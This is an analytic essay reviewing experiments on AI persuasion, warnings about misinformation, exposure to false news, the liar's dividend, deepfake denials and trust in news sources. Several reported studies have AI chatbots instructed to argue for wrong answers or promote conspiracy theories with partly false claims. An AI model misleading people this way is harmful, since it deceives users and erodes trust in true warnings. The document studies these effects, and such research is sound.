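Orchinik and Rand's data can't show whether the warning made participants more discerning. Their study used contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they leave persuasion toward beneficial or accurate conclusions to future work. A warned participant who moved half as far may have noticed that the evidence was one-sided, or she may have become more reluctant to believe anything a chatbot tells her. In the second case, the same warning would also halve the effect of a chatbot that correctly explained why she should boil her water.

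*Just the Facts* comes closest to a test with true conclusions. In it, AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and the researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 points among people who weren't told. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so telling people may have weakened the effect somewhat. But the researchers estimated a probability of 97 percent or more that at least half of the effect remained, so a loss as large as Orchinik and Rand's looks unlikely.

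That is the pattern one would hope for, with a warning reducing the effect of a weak case more than that of a strong one. But the two warnings also differed. The conspiracy believers read that the AI had a goal but nothing about manipulation or selective evidence, and this milder wording might explain why their warning had less effect.

Distrust of AI is a fairly weak defence against its arguments. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people, in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory. The arguments worked better on people who trusted AI more, but those one standard deviation below average in trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points.

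### An assistant that is always wrong

People might learn to discount AI from experience rather than from warnings. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 reasoning questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI argued only for right answers with some participants and only for wrong answers with others.

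The third of their four experiments set the hardest test. The fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of participants it talked out of the right one:

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
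| Participants never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People learned to discount a bad adviser when they could see the correct answers. Without that feedback, they followed an assistant that had given four wrong answers at least as readily as one that had given four right answers (the difference in the bottom row could easily be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but it persuaded them about as often (89 percent of the time, against 90 percent). The instructions had told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

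Trust in the assistant began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the assistant proved reliable. Levine's truth-default theory predicts roughly what happened, with the correct answer triggering suspicion. People seldom have a correct answer to check a political argument against, so this trigger may never occur.

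People who knew the subject were somewhat harder to mislead. Pooling their experiments, the researchers estimated that the AI would talk 82 percent of people out of a right answer they were half sure of, and 60 percent out of one they were 90 percent sure of. For wrong answers, the estimates were 83 and 77 percent. Confidence therefore made people more resistant when they were right than when they were wrong. Stubbornness alone would have had the same effect in both cases, so this is mild evidence of discernment, though the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

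The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and everyone received feedback. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those with an AI worked it out. Knowing this didn't help them resist. AI advisers persuaded people in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 65 percent for human advisers.

However, a poor record hurt the AI more than it hurt human advisers. An AI that had been right four times out of four won the last conversation 90 percent of the time, and one that had been right only twice won 55 percent. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, not a significant difference. People who got feedback were therefore ready to distrust an AI that deserved it. Each participant dealt with the same adviser throughout, so nobody knows whether they would have carried that distrust over to another chatbot.

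### More trust after being misled

People who never find out that an AI misled them may end up trusting AI more. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the conspiracy experiments described earlier. In one experiment, participants' trust in generative AI rose more when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory they half believed than when it argued against it. They also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative, although about a quarter of the checkable claims in those arguments were false. In a second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, the gap in trust was about the same size but fell just short of statistical significance.

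After the final measurements in the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for the conspiracy that the AI had misled them, then had another AI correct its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started, so the second AI moved people further than the first had. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers vouched for the second AI and the correction came within minutes. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who catch one AI lying stop listening to the next.

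However, across all four experiments, with 3,996 people, those who used AI often were harder to persuade. Long exposure may have taught them to discount AI. But the experiments did not assign people to use AI often, so frequent users may be harder to persuade for some other reason, such as knowing more about the subjects they discussed.

### Real photographs and human writers under suspicion

Publishers that use AI content might also lose readers, even if the content makes no argument less convincing. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read an article from *The Conversation* about protests in California. Some saw the original agency photograph and others saw a nearly identical AI image. Half of each group also saw a label stating the image's source. Between 36 and 40 percent of every group then signed up for the outlet's newsletter,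 so neither the image nor the label made much difference on average.

But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when they had seen the real photograph. Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47 percent said AI had made it.

Both figures should be read cautiously. The researchers asked about AI only after the sign-up decision, and participants had to answer yes or no, so many of the 47 percent may have been guessing. Participants' beliefs also weren't randomly assigned, so readers who already disliked the outlet might have been quicker to call its photograph fake. To get around this, Adena and colleagues used the labels, which they had assigned at random and which made some people more likely to believe the image was AI. That analysis confirms that the belief lowers people's opinion of the outlet, but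 it is too imprecise to show whether the belief reduces sign-ups. One participant who saw the AI label under the picture concluded that AI had written the whole article.

Writers face the same suspicion. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 4.4 percent of 863 critical Amazon reviews accused the book under review of being AI-written. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI, but it was also 5.7 percent for gardening books. Sometimes several reviewers of one book cited independent evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" just to mean shallow. The study can't establish how many accusations were false, because nobody knows who wrote the books.

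Some accusations of AI use are false. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a university professor accused of using AI to write emails and a student accused by her professor. Both are autistic, and both thought this had made their writing look machine-made. Such cases don't show how often false accusations happen, but suspicion is common enough that two Reddit communities exist to judge whether online media is AI-made. In *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviews Jaron Mink, a computer scientist whose team analysed 222,000 comments from these communities.

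Mistaking a person for an AI doesn't seem to make the person's arguments much less persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 53 percent of the participants with a human adviser guessed afterwards that it had been an AI. The success rates of advisers taken for AI and those taken for human were within four points of each other. Only about 120 people had human advisers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

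Suspicion seems to affect whether people want to return to a source more than whether its arguments persuade them. If so, a large volume of AI writing could shrink an honest author's audience without making her less persuasive to those who still read her. Persuasion experiments would not detect this loss of readers, because every participant reads the argument.

### What paid volunteers can't reveal

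Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour to talk to a chatbot, so their experiment doesn't show how many people would avoid one if they weren't paid. If nine in ten people outside the laboratory learned to close the window as soon as a stranger's chatbot greeted them, the chatbot would move the average person by 1.3 points, but an experiment with paid volunteers would still measure 13.

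The number of exposures also matters. Jones and colleagues' participants had five conversations in one sitting, which is many for this research, but people formed their habits about banner ads and unknown callers over years. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question.

Participants also heard from one persuader at a time, whereas a voter during an election might hear 37 claims for a policy from one chatbot and 37 against it from another. Scott Alexander stopped trusting his reaction to books on ancient history after finding the cranks and their critics equally convincing. Few participants in these experiments had a similar chance to learn not to trust how convincing an argument feels. Those who heard a conspiracy theory promoted and then refuted had the most similar experience, but the researchers told them which AI to believe.

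A randomized experiment also can't show whether the whole public has become somewhat harder to persuade, because the change would affect both the treated group and the comparison group. It would appear only as effects that shrink from year to year, and so far they haven't. The messages in the label experiment moved people by 9.7 points in July 2024, and the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved them by about 13 points in 2025 and 2026. But the AI had improved in the meantime, and the later experiments used conversations instead of written messages, so resistance could be growing without showing up in these figures.

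Researchers could test this cheaply by showing the four messages from 2024 to a new sample every year. Since the words would stay the same, a steady decline in their persuasive effect would have to come from changes in the readers, or from news that had changed the debate about those policies. Gallegos and colleagues recommend repeating their study as people become more familiar with AI.

### An experiment that could settle it

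A full test would have to expose people to a lot of AI persuasion. Researchers could recruit people for six months and randomly vary how many persuasive AI messages they received on their phones. One group would get only neutral messages of the same length. Another would get one persuasive message a week. A third would get several a day, all arguing the same way, and a fourth would get as many from rival AIs that contradicted each other. The researchers would later tell half of each group that got persuasive messages which ones had misled them, because feedback made so much difference to Jones and colleagues' participants. Nobody would be paid for opening a message, so the researchers could also count how many people stopped reading.

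At the end, an apparently unrelated organization would ask everyone to judge arguments for unfamiliar claims, half of them true. Each argument would come from a labeled AI, an unnamed person or a named expert, chosen at random. The researchers could then calculate d′ and c separately for each kind of source. If people in the flooded groups accepted fewer false claims and as many true ones, they would have become more discerning. If they rejected the AI's true claims but still accepted the expert's, their distrust would be limited to AI. The flood would have caused generalized distrust only if they also accepted fewer of the expert's true claims.

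The experiment would have to be big. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that 500 people per label would usually be enough to detect a 3-point difference. The number needed rises with the square of the precision, so 180 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference, which is about half the effect of a typical AI message. Detecting a 1-point loss in the expert's influence would take about 4,500 people per group, or 18,000 across the four groups.

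The experiment would also mislead thousands of people for months. Using harmless subjects, such as the smoothness of billiard balls, would reduce the damage, and Costello and colleagues' corrections worked well, at least when they were immediate. But people may forgive a chatbot more easily for misleading them about billiard balls than about a vaccine, so if the experiment found no generalized distrust, a sceptic could fairly reply that the deception had been too mild to cause it.

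## Does contact with falsehood make people doubt the truth?

No experiment has exposed people to heavy AI persuasion for six months and then tested how they treat an honest expert, but researchers have run much smaller versions with false headlines. They have also tested the effect of telling people that falsehoods are common. Outside the laboratory, people who see a lot of false news usually hear warnings about it too. The remedy depends on which of the two causes the doubt. Platforms should remove more falsehoods if those are the cause, but a public campaign against AI manipulation could do more damage than the manipulation itself if the warnings are responsible.

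### How sceptical people are to begin with

Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations, and leaned only slightly toward doubt, by 0.32. Among the 42,074 participants for whom they had individual answers, 80 percent rated true news as more accurate, and 59 percent leaned toward doubt.

Politics explains part of the lean towards scepticism. People were much more sceptical of news that suited the other side, and had no significant lean towards belief or doubt on news that suited their own. They told true news from false about equally well in both cases. Mercier would expect this of stubborn listeners.

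Whether people lean toward belief or doubt also depends on which falsehoods researchers choose. Most researchers take them from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which presumably pick claims striking enough to be worth checking. Three papers used headlines that software had collected as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false, and tended to believe too much. A competent AI persuader would probably write falsehoods more like those headlines than like the ones on Snopes, so people may trust mass AI persuasion too much at first, even if they are too sceptical of the news.

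### Reading more false headlines

In two online experiments for *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked 2,735 Americans to rate the accuracy of about 18 headlines each. The share of false headlines ranged from 17 percent in one group to 83 percent in another. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they didn't rate the headlines as any less accurate. They were also no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, though they were more overconfident in their ability to do it.

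Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) had described the same experiments differently in the preprint. They wrote that seeing more false news made people more likely to reject true headlines, and the subtitle mentioned "skepticism in news judgment" where the published one has "overconfidence". The published version is the better guide because it gives the researchers' later reading of their data.

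Participants arguably should have become more sceptical of the headlines. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reader in the signal detection example, who has a d′ of 1.37, would set a lax cut-off if she knew that 15 of the 18 headlines were true, and would accept about 97 percent of the true ones. If she knew that only 3 were true, she would set a stricter one and accept about 31 percent of the true ones. The participants made no such adjustment, perhaps because they judged each headline by its content. A survey that measured only their trust in the news would have shown growing distrust, although they believed individual headlines as readily as before.

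The best-known evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from *Misinformation in action* (2020), by Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues. They surveyed 3,000 Americans before and after the 2018 midterm elections, and 227 of them agreed to install software that recorded the websites they visited. Visiting at least one site from a list of fake news sources predicted a 5 percent fall in trust in the media, whatever the person's politics.

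This can't show that the fake news caused the fall in trust. Ognyanova and colleagues controlled for each person's trust in the media a month earlier, but something in between, such as an infuriating news report, could have both lowered someone's trust and sent them to fringe sites. The 8 percent who let researchers track their browsing may also be unusual.

Even if fake news caused the fall in media trust, the pattern doesn't look like generalized distrust. Visitors to fake news sites came to trust political institutions more, by 4 percent overall and by 8 percent for Congress. The sites mostly leaned right and Republicans held power, so moderates and conservatives trusted the government more after visiting them, while strong liberals trusted it less. Fake news sites also often accuse the mainstream media of bias and incompetence. Some readers may have lost trust in the media because they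 believed these accusations, which would mean they trusted the fake news sites too much.

A similar problem affects an experiment by van der Meer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* They had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read a false article gave lower ratings than people who had read about the restoration of a painting. But one of the two false articles denied that humans cause climate change, and all the headlines shown after it were consistent with human-caused climate change, so anyone the article had persuaded would naturally doubt them. The other false article claimed that elites use the media to manipulate the public. This gave readers a reason to doubt every headline, but the article's effect was weaker.

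Still, van der Meer and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether readers already leaned toward the false claim, which counts somewhat against this explanation. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by asking people whether they believed the article. If people who recognized it as false still doubted the headlines, that would show spillover.

### Hearing that falsehoods are everywhere

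Another group in the same experiment read a warning that misinformation is widespread. They also gave the true headlines lower ratings, although they had read nothing that contradicted those headlines. Van der Meer and colleagues used only true headlines because most news is true and a few false items might have made people suspicious. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the warning also made readers better at rejecting falsehoods.

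Tulin and colleagues included false items in their Canadian experiment. The disinformation video raised "fake" answers by roughly 4 percentage points but did not improve discernment. An improvement would have been surprising, since the video gave no advice on how to spot a fake. Participants had little discernment to begin with, at an average d′ of 0.15. Someone with that score and no bias toward belief or disbelief would believe 53 percent of true items and 47 percent of false ones.

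A third group watched a video of the same AI tools producing a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. They didn't call significantly more news fake than people who saw no video, but they also didn't differ significantly from the disinformation group. It is therefore unclear whether just seeing what AI can do raises doubt.

Participants who hadn't heard of generative AI before the experiment had 33 percent higher odds of calling an item fake than those who had, about twice the increase that the disinformation video produced. If knowing about AI steadily eroded belief, those who had heard of it should have been more suspicious. But other differences between the groups, such as age or interest in the news, could explain the result.

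The largest test of warnings and similar measures is by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on a mock Facebook page, then asked how accurate several true and false statements were on a four-point scale. The posts contained a fact-check, advice on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, each in an existing version and one that the researchers hoped would do less harm. These are the American results, compared with a group that saw none of these measures:

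| What people saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
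| The same, adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

A fall of 0.13 is equivalent to about one reader in eight moving down one step on the scale. In Poland, four of the six versions lowered belief in true statements by similar amounts. In Hong Kong, none had a significant effect on either kind of statement, possibly because the participants there were younger.

Hoes and colleagues write in their summary that all the interventions made factual information less credible, but their own results are more mixed. The ordinary tips for spotting fake news didn't significantly lower belief in true statements in any of the three places. (A later author correction by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) discloses funding from Facebook's owner, Meta. Facebook publishes tips of this kind.)

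The measures lowered belief in particular items but mostly left trust in institutions such as journalists and scientists unchanged. Altay and colleagues found the opposite, with false headlines lowering trust in the news but not belief in particular items. The fall in belief is more worrying for someone issuing a true warning, because a resident may believe a report about her water even if she distrusts "the media", or doubt it even if she trusts scientists in general.

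The American effects had all disappeared a week later. The distrust of advertisements that Darke and Ritchie found was still there after 24 hours, so both results could fit a doubt that lasts for days. But people who hear about AI fakes every few days might never fully recover. The comparison groups had also heard plenty of warnings before they took part, so these experiments can measure only the effect of one more warning.

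### When the guilty call the evidence fake

A person caught doing something wrong can exploit other people's doubts. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, for example, someone filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might claim that somebody cloned his voice to fake a recording of an unlawful order. This claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, presumably because the prosecution still has to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine.

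Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can sway voters by falsely calling a true story fake. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 Americans read a text or watched a video about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then stayed silent or falsely called the story fake. When denying the story, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or blamed political opponents.

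After written reports, the denial about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the denial blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44 percent to about a third. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile. After videos, a denial raised support in only one of four tests. In that test, held in November 2022 just after an election, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

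Awareness of AI fakes may have contributed little to these gains. Calling the story fake worked better than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, and politicians could make plain denials before AI fakes existed. But Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, which their experiments couldn't test.

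It is also unclear whether people supported the politician because they doubted the story. When participants in the last experiment were asked directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44 percent of those who saw no denial said yes, compared with about 35 percent of those who saw one. Earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, found no significant change in belief. In every experiment that measured general trust in the media, trust was no lower when the politician denied the story than when he or she stayed silent, so falsely calling one story fake apparently helps the liar without making people doubt everything else.

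Experts who warn about a danger usually rely on written evidence. A company that has polluted a town's water will more often face a leaked memo or a table of test results than a video, and it could call either one a fabrication. But a laboratory can check the results by repeating the water test, which isn't possible with a politician's remark.

### Has video lost its advantage?

Schiff and colleagues finished their research before AI video became convincing. A newer experiment, run at the beginning of 2024, suggests that video may now be easier to deny. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words in a speech. The participants read a claim that the politician had been drunk, and then a statement in which the politician either apologized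 or said the video was a deepfake.

| Average rating out of 7 | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| First politician's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Second politician's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| How far the first video seemed manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| How far the second video seemed manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

These differences are large, but an apology is a poor comparison because it confirms that the politician was drunk at work. That admission would hurt ratings of leadership even if nobody had heard of deepfakes. In the researchers' analysis, the deepfake claim raised those ratings by 1.22 points compared with the apology, but only about 0.20 of that came from people's greater suspicion of the video. A third group that read no statement could have shown whether lying was better than silence.

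The participants' uncertainty about real footage is more informative. People who had just read the first politician's apology were still undecided, on average, about whether the video was genuine, even though the politician had admitted that it was. They rated it 4.09, where 4 meant "undecided". The definition of deepfakes that everyone read before answering may have caused some of this doubt. Trust in the media was about the same in both groups.

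People are also selective about which videos they doubt. The Social Science Research Council summarizes research by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), who found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Pfänder and Altay's data show a similar political lean. Someone who doubts only the recordings she dislikes does not distrust everything, but she will also resist a true warning that offends her politics.

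People can also doubt too little. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* examined how viewers reacted to a deepfake of someone appearing to confess, for example to a crime, in three experiments with 673 people. The video still influenced people despite a warning that it was fake, which suggests that people don't discount everything they suspect.

The Grohmann experiment is almost three years old, and AI video has improved a lot since. A repeat should use a larger and more varied sample, include a silent politician for comparison, and mix a few deepfakes in with the real videos. That would show whether people have become better at telling real videos from fake ones or just more doubtful of video.

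### What happens to recordings without proof

The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an inference, in which a denial is more believable the more common people think fakes are. Cameras can attach a digital signature that proves where a recording came from, which removes the dividend for signed recordings but raises it for unsigned ones.

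Suppose 1,000 incriminating recordings are circulating, 800 of them genuine and 200 fake. A viewer who can't tell them apart should give each a 20 percent chance of being fake. Now suppose 720 of the genuine ones carry a signature that can't be forged, so nobody can credibly deny them. Of the remaining 280 recordings, 200 are fake, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to 71 percent.

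A good detector would undo most of this. If it caught 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine recordings, 76 genuine unsigned recordings and 20 fakes would pass. A recording that passed would then have a 21 percent chance of being fake. In practice, detectors tend to fall behind the newest generators, and they wrongly flag some genuine phone footage.

Viewers are justified in being more doubtful of unsigned recordings, because once most honest recordings are signed, the unsigned ones are less reliable as a group. This doubt hurts honest witnesses whose phones are too old to sign recordings, and those who remove the signature because it could identify them. An employee who secretly films waste going into a river might remove it for that reason.

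### Raising belief in what is true

In Hoes and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the fact-check improved Americans' discernment, the gap between their belief in true statements and their belief in false ones. Both lowered belief in false statements by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The version that stressed who made the claim also lowered belief in true statements by about 0.16 standard deviations, while the version that stressed the claim itself had no significant effect on that belief.

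Fact-checkers probably can't avoid all spillover by leaving out the speaker's name, because the results were reversed in Poland. There, the fact-check that stressed the claim lowered belief in true statements, while the one that stressed the speaker didn't do so significantly. Neither detectably improved discernment. The difference between the two versions is therefore probably due to chance.

Van der Meer and colleagues' experiment also favours specific corrections. Reading a false article on its own lowered people's credibility ratings of the true headlines, but a group that also read a fact-check of the article rated those headlines about as credible as people who had read about the painting. Unlike the correction, the general warning did harm, perhaps because it left readers to guess which claims to reject.

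They also tried a message explaining that misinformation is potentially serious but makes up a small part of what people see. Readers of this message gave true headlines higher ratings than people who had read the false article or the warning, but not higher than people who had read about the painting, which shows only that the message did no detectable harm. Nobody read the warning and then the reassurance, so the experiment can't show whether reassurance repairs the damage. Adding a similar point to news coverage didn't prevent spillover in Hoes and colleagues' experiment.

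A more direct approach is to teach people how to recognize reliable news. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), cited by Tulin and colleagues, found that tips promoting reliable news improved discernment and raised trust in traditional media. This combination is the most promising because the tips help readers decide what to believe as well as what to reject.

If 95 percent of what people read is true, raising acceptance of true items by 1 percentage point prevents as many mistakes as lowering acceptance of false ones by 19 points. Van der Meer and colleagues describe a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, which found that small gains in accepting reliable news do more good than reducing belief in misinformation.

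Mass AI persuasion could change that by making false claims more common. In the American results, the fact-check that stressed the speaker reduced belief in false statements about three times as much as belief in true ones, so it does more good than harm if more than about 23 percent of what people read is false. For news coverage of misinformation, the threshold is about 47 percent. Both thresholds assume that all mistakes are equally harmful and that the effects on a handful of statements extend to everything people read. On those assumptions, if AI raised the share of false claims in someone's reading from 5 to 30 percent, the fact-check would go from harmful to helpful, but a news report about how much misinformation there is would still do more harm than good.

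## Does distrust reach every source, or send people to trusted ones?

A general warning about misinformation can make people doubt true statements too, at least for a while. In the experiments that found this, researchers chose what people read, but in daily life warier readers can choose their own sources. They might give up on the news, or they might skip strangers' posts and spend more time with newspapers they trust. If most people turned to trusted newspapers, a true warning published there could reach more readers than before, even if each of them trusted it slightly less.

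### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers and a small share of its website visitors to take a short quiz, and 17,199 people did. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The other half saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say which countries they came from.

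The researchers wanted the AI quiz to show people how hard the task is. Participants got 28 percent of its questions right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing randomly among the four options. They got 88 percent right in the country quiz.

People who had taken the AI quiz were more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every source a little less:

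| | Average trust after the country quiz (0 to 3) | How much lower after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | 0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 |
| Bild (a tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 |

These changes are small. For the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the fall is as if about one reader in fifty had moved down one step on the scale. Campante and colleagues (2025) put the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in their working paper, but at 0.05 in their 2026 slides. The difference probably comes from what they averaged. Trust in a typical source fell by about 0.06 standard deviations, but a combined index of all six sources fell by about 0.09, because people differ less on the index than on any one source.

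The newspaper tracked about 6,000 of the participants on its website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 percent more visits to its pages than they otherwise would have, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The increase then shrank, and from the sixth day the researchers could no longer detect it. After five months, about 3 percent of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 percent of the other group, a difference of about 1.1 percentage points.

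The result for cancellations is less secure than the percentages suggest, since it depends on about 35 people. Oddly, the gap kept growing for months after the extra visits had stopped. One possible explanation is that people think about cancelling only occasionally, and some of them remembered the quiz when they did. The researchers ruled out some more ordinary explanations for the extra visits, such as a new taste for quizzes, since the result was the same when they left out people who took other surveys on the site.

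A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, detected no effect of the quiz on concern or on trust in any source. It was precise enough to rule out an effect on concern close to the original 0.31. So there is no sign that the quiz had a lasting effect on people's attitudes.

The Süddeutsche Zeitung ran the quiz itself, which may have suggested that its journalists could spot fakes that readers had missed. The same quiz from a stranger might not have sent anyone to the newspaper.

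### How a source can lose trust and gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Every source makes errors, and readers want accurate information, so demand for a source falls as the variance of its errors rises. AI fakes would add the same amount of variance, Δ, to every source that did nothing about them. A careful source catches some of the fakes, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

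If a careful source becomes less accurate, readers should trust it less, but they may still use it more if other sources are losing accuracy faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how careful the source has to be. Suppose a newspaper has a variance of 1 and a social media feed has a variance of 4. A reader splits her time between them in proportion to their accuracy, which is one divided by the variance. AI then adds 4 to the feed's variance and up to 4 to the newspaper's.

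| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Newspaper's share of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Newspaper catches no fakes | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Newspaper catches half | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| Newspaper catches 90% | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

The newspaper gains only if it catches more than three-quarters of the fakes. In general, a source gains only if α is smaller than its original variance divided by the feed's. A very accurate source therefore has to be very good at catching fakes, because the same number of errors does more damage to a good record than to a bad one.

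The example also assumes that she spends as much time on the news as before. If she cut that time by more than about 6 percent, she would spend less time even on the newspaper that catches 90 percent of the fakes. The model therefore can't predict what happens if people respond to AI fakes by spending less time on the news.

In an extended version of the model, sources can pay to catch more fakes. Trustworthy sources then charge more and still sell more, while less trustworthy ones have to charge less. That would help careful newspapers, but it would leave some people with only the cheap sources.

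### What readers blame

The experiments on press coverage of misinformation, described earlier, were more encouraging. Reading such coverage lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print. It did so by making them value the norms of traditional journalism more, and it had no measurable effect on their trust in politics.

Trust in a respected newspaper rose in those experiments and fell in Germany, perhaps because the German readers already rated theirs 2.91 out of 3 for trust, which left almost no room for an increase. The messages also differed. Most press coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media, so readers learn which source to avoid. The quiz showed people that they couldn't trust their own eyes, without blaming any source. This difference fits the research on deceptive advertising, in which distrust spread to whatever category people held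 responsible.

Newspapers compete with social media, so readers have some reason to discount a newspaper that blames it. Higher trust in print also doesn't guarantee that people will believe what they read there. In Hoes and colleagues' experiment, similar coverage lowered Americans' belief in true statements.

Readers may also suspect that a newspaper uses AI itself. Adena and colleagues found that British readers who thought an article's picture was AI-generated were less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter. In the model, these readers would have concluded that the outlet was failing to catch fakes or even adding to them. The Süddeutsche Zeitung could benefit from AI fakes only because its readers thought the fakes came from elsewhere.

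### People without a trusted source

About 94 percent of the people who took the German quiz already subscribed to the newspaper, and about half were 60 or older. They already had a source they trusted almost completely, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who don't have one.

Participants who rarely visited the site did not visit it more after the AI quiz, but they read so little to begin with that a rise or fall of about a fifth could have gone undetected. The extra visits came from people who had found their quiz hard. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, written for a publishers' trade body, takes this as a sign that people lean on reliable sources once they see how hard it is to judge for themselves. That may be right, but the researchers didn't assign difficulty at random. They also wrote in their preregistered plan (Campante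 2025, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*) that differences between such groups could go either way.

A larger trial won't fill this gap, because its participants were all subscribers too. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to split about 150,000 people into three groups. One group would be emailed an article on spotting deepfake videos, another would be emailed a different article, and the third would get nothing. Comparing the two emailed groups will at least show whether the deepfake article does more than another article from the newspaper.

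Many people have little trust in the news. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reports that 34 percent of American adults in 2025 had no confidence at all in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, and another 36 percent had "not very much". The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 Digital News Report and found that 37 percent trusted the news, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

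These figures come from questions about the news in general, so they don't show that people trust nothing. Someone who thinks most news is rubbish may still believe her local paper. The Digital News Report's lead author says that people largely still trust the news providers they know best. In an extreme example, the German readers trusted the Süddeutsche Zeitung more than ten times as much as X, and the quiz barely changed that.

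But people don't necessarily use the sources they trust. According to GIJN's *'Unsettled Time'* (2026), 32 percent trusted news from search engines, 22 percent news on social media and 20 percent answers from AI. Yet The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of online news, reaching 54 percent of people. Convenience evidently matters a lot. A person who distrusts her feed may still scroll through it, and if she sees a water warning there, she will need a reason to check it elsewhere.

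### When the trusted source is unreliable

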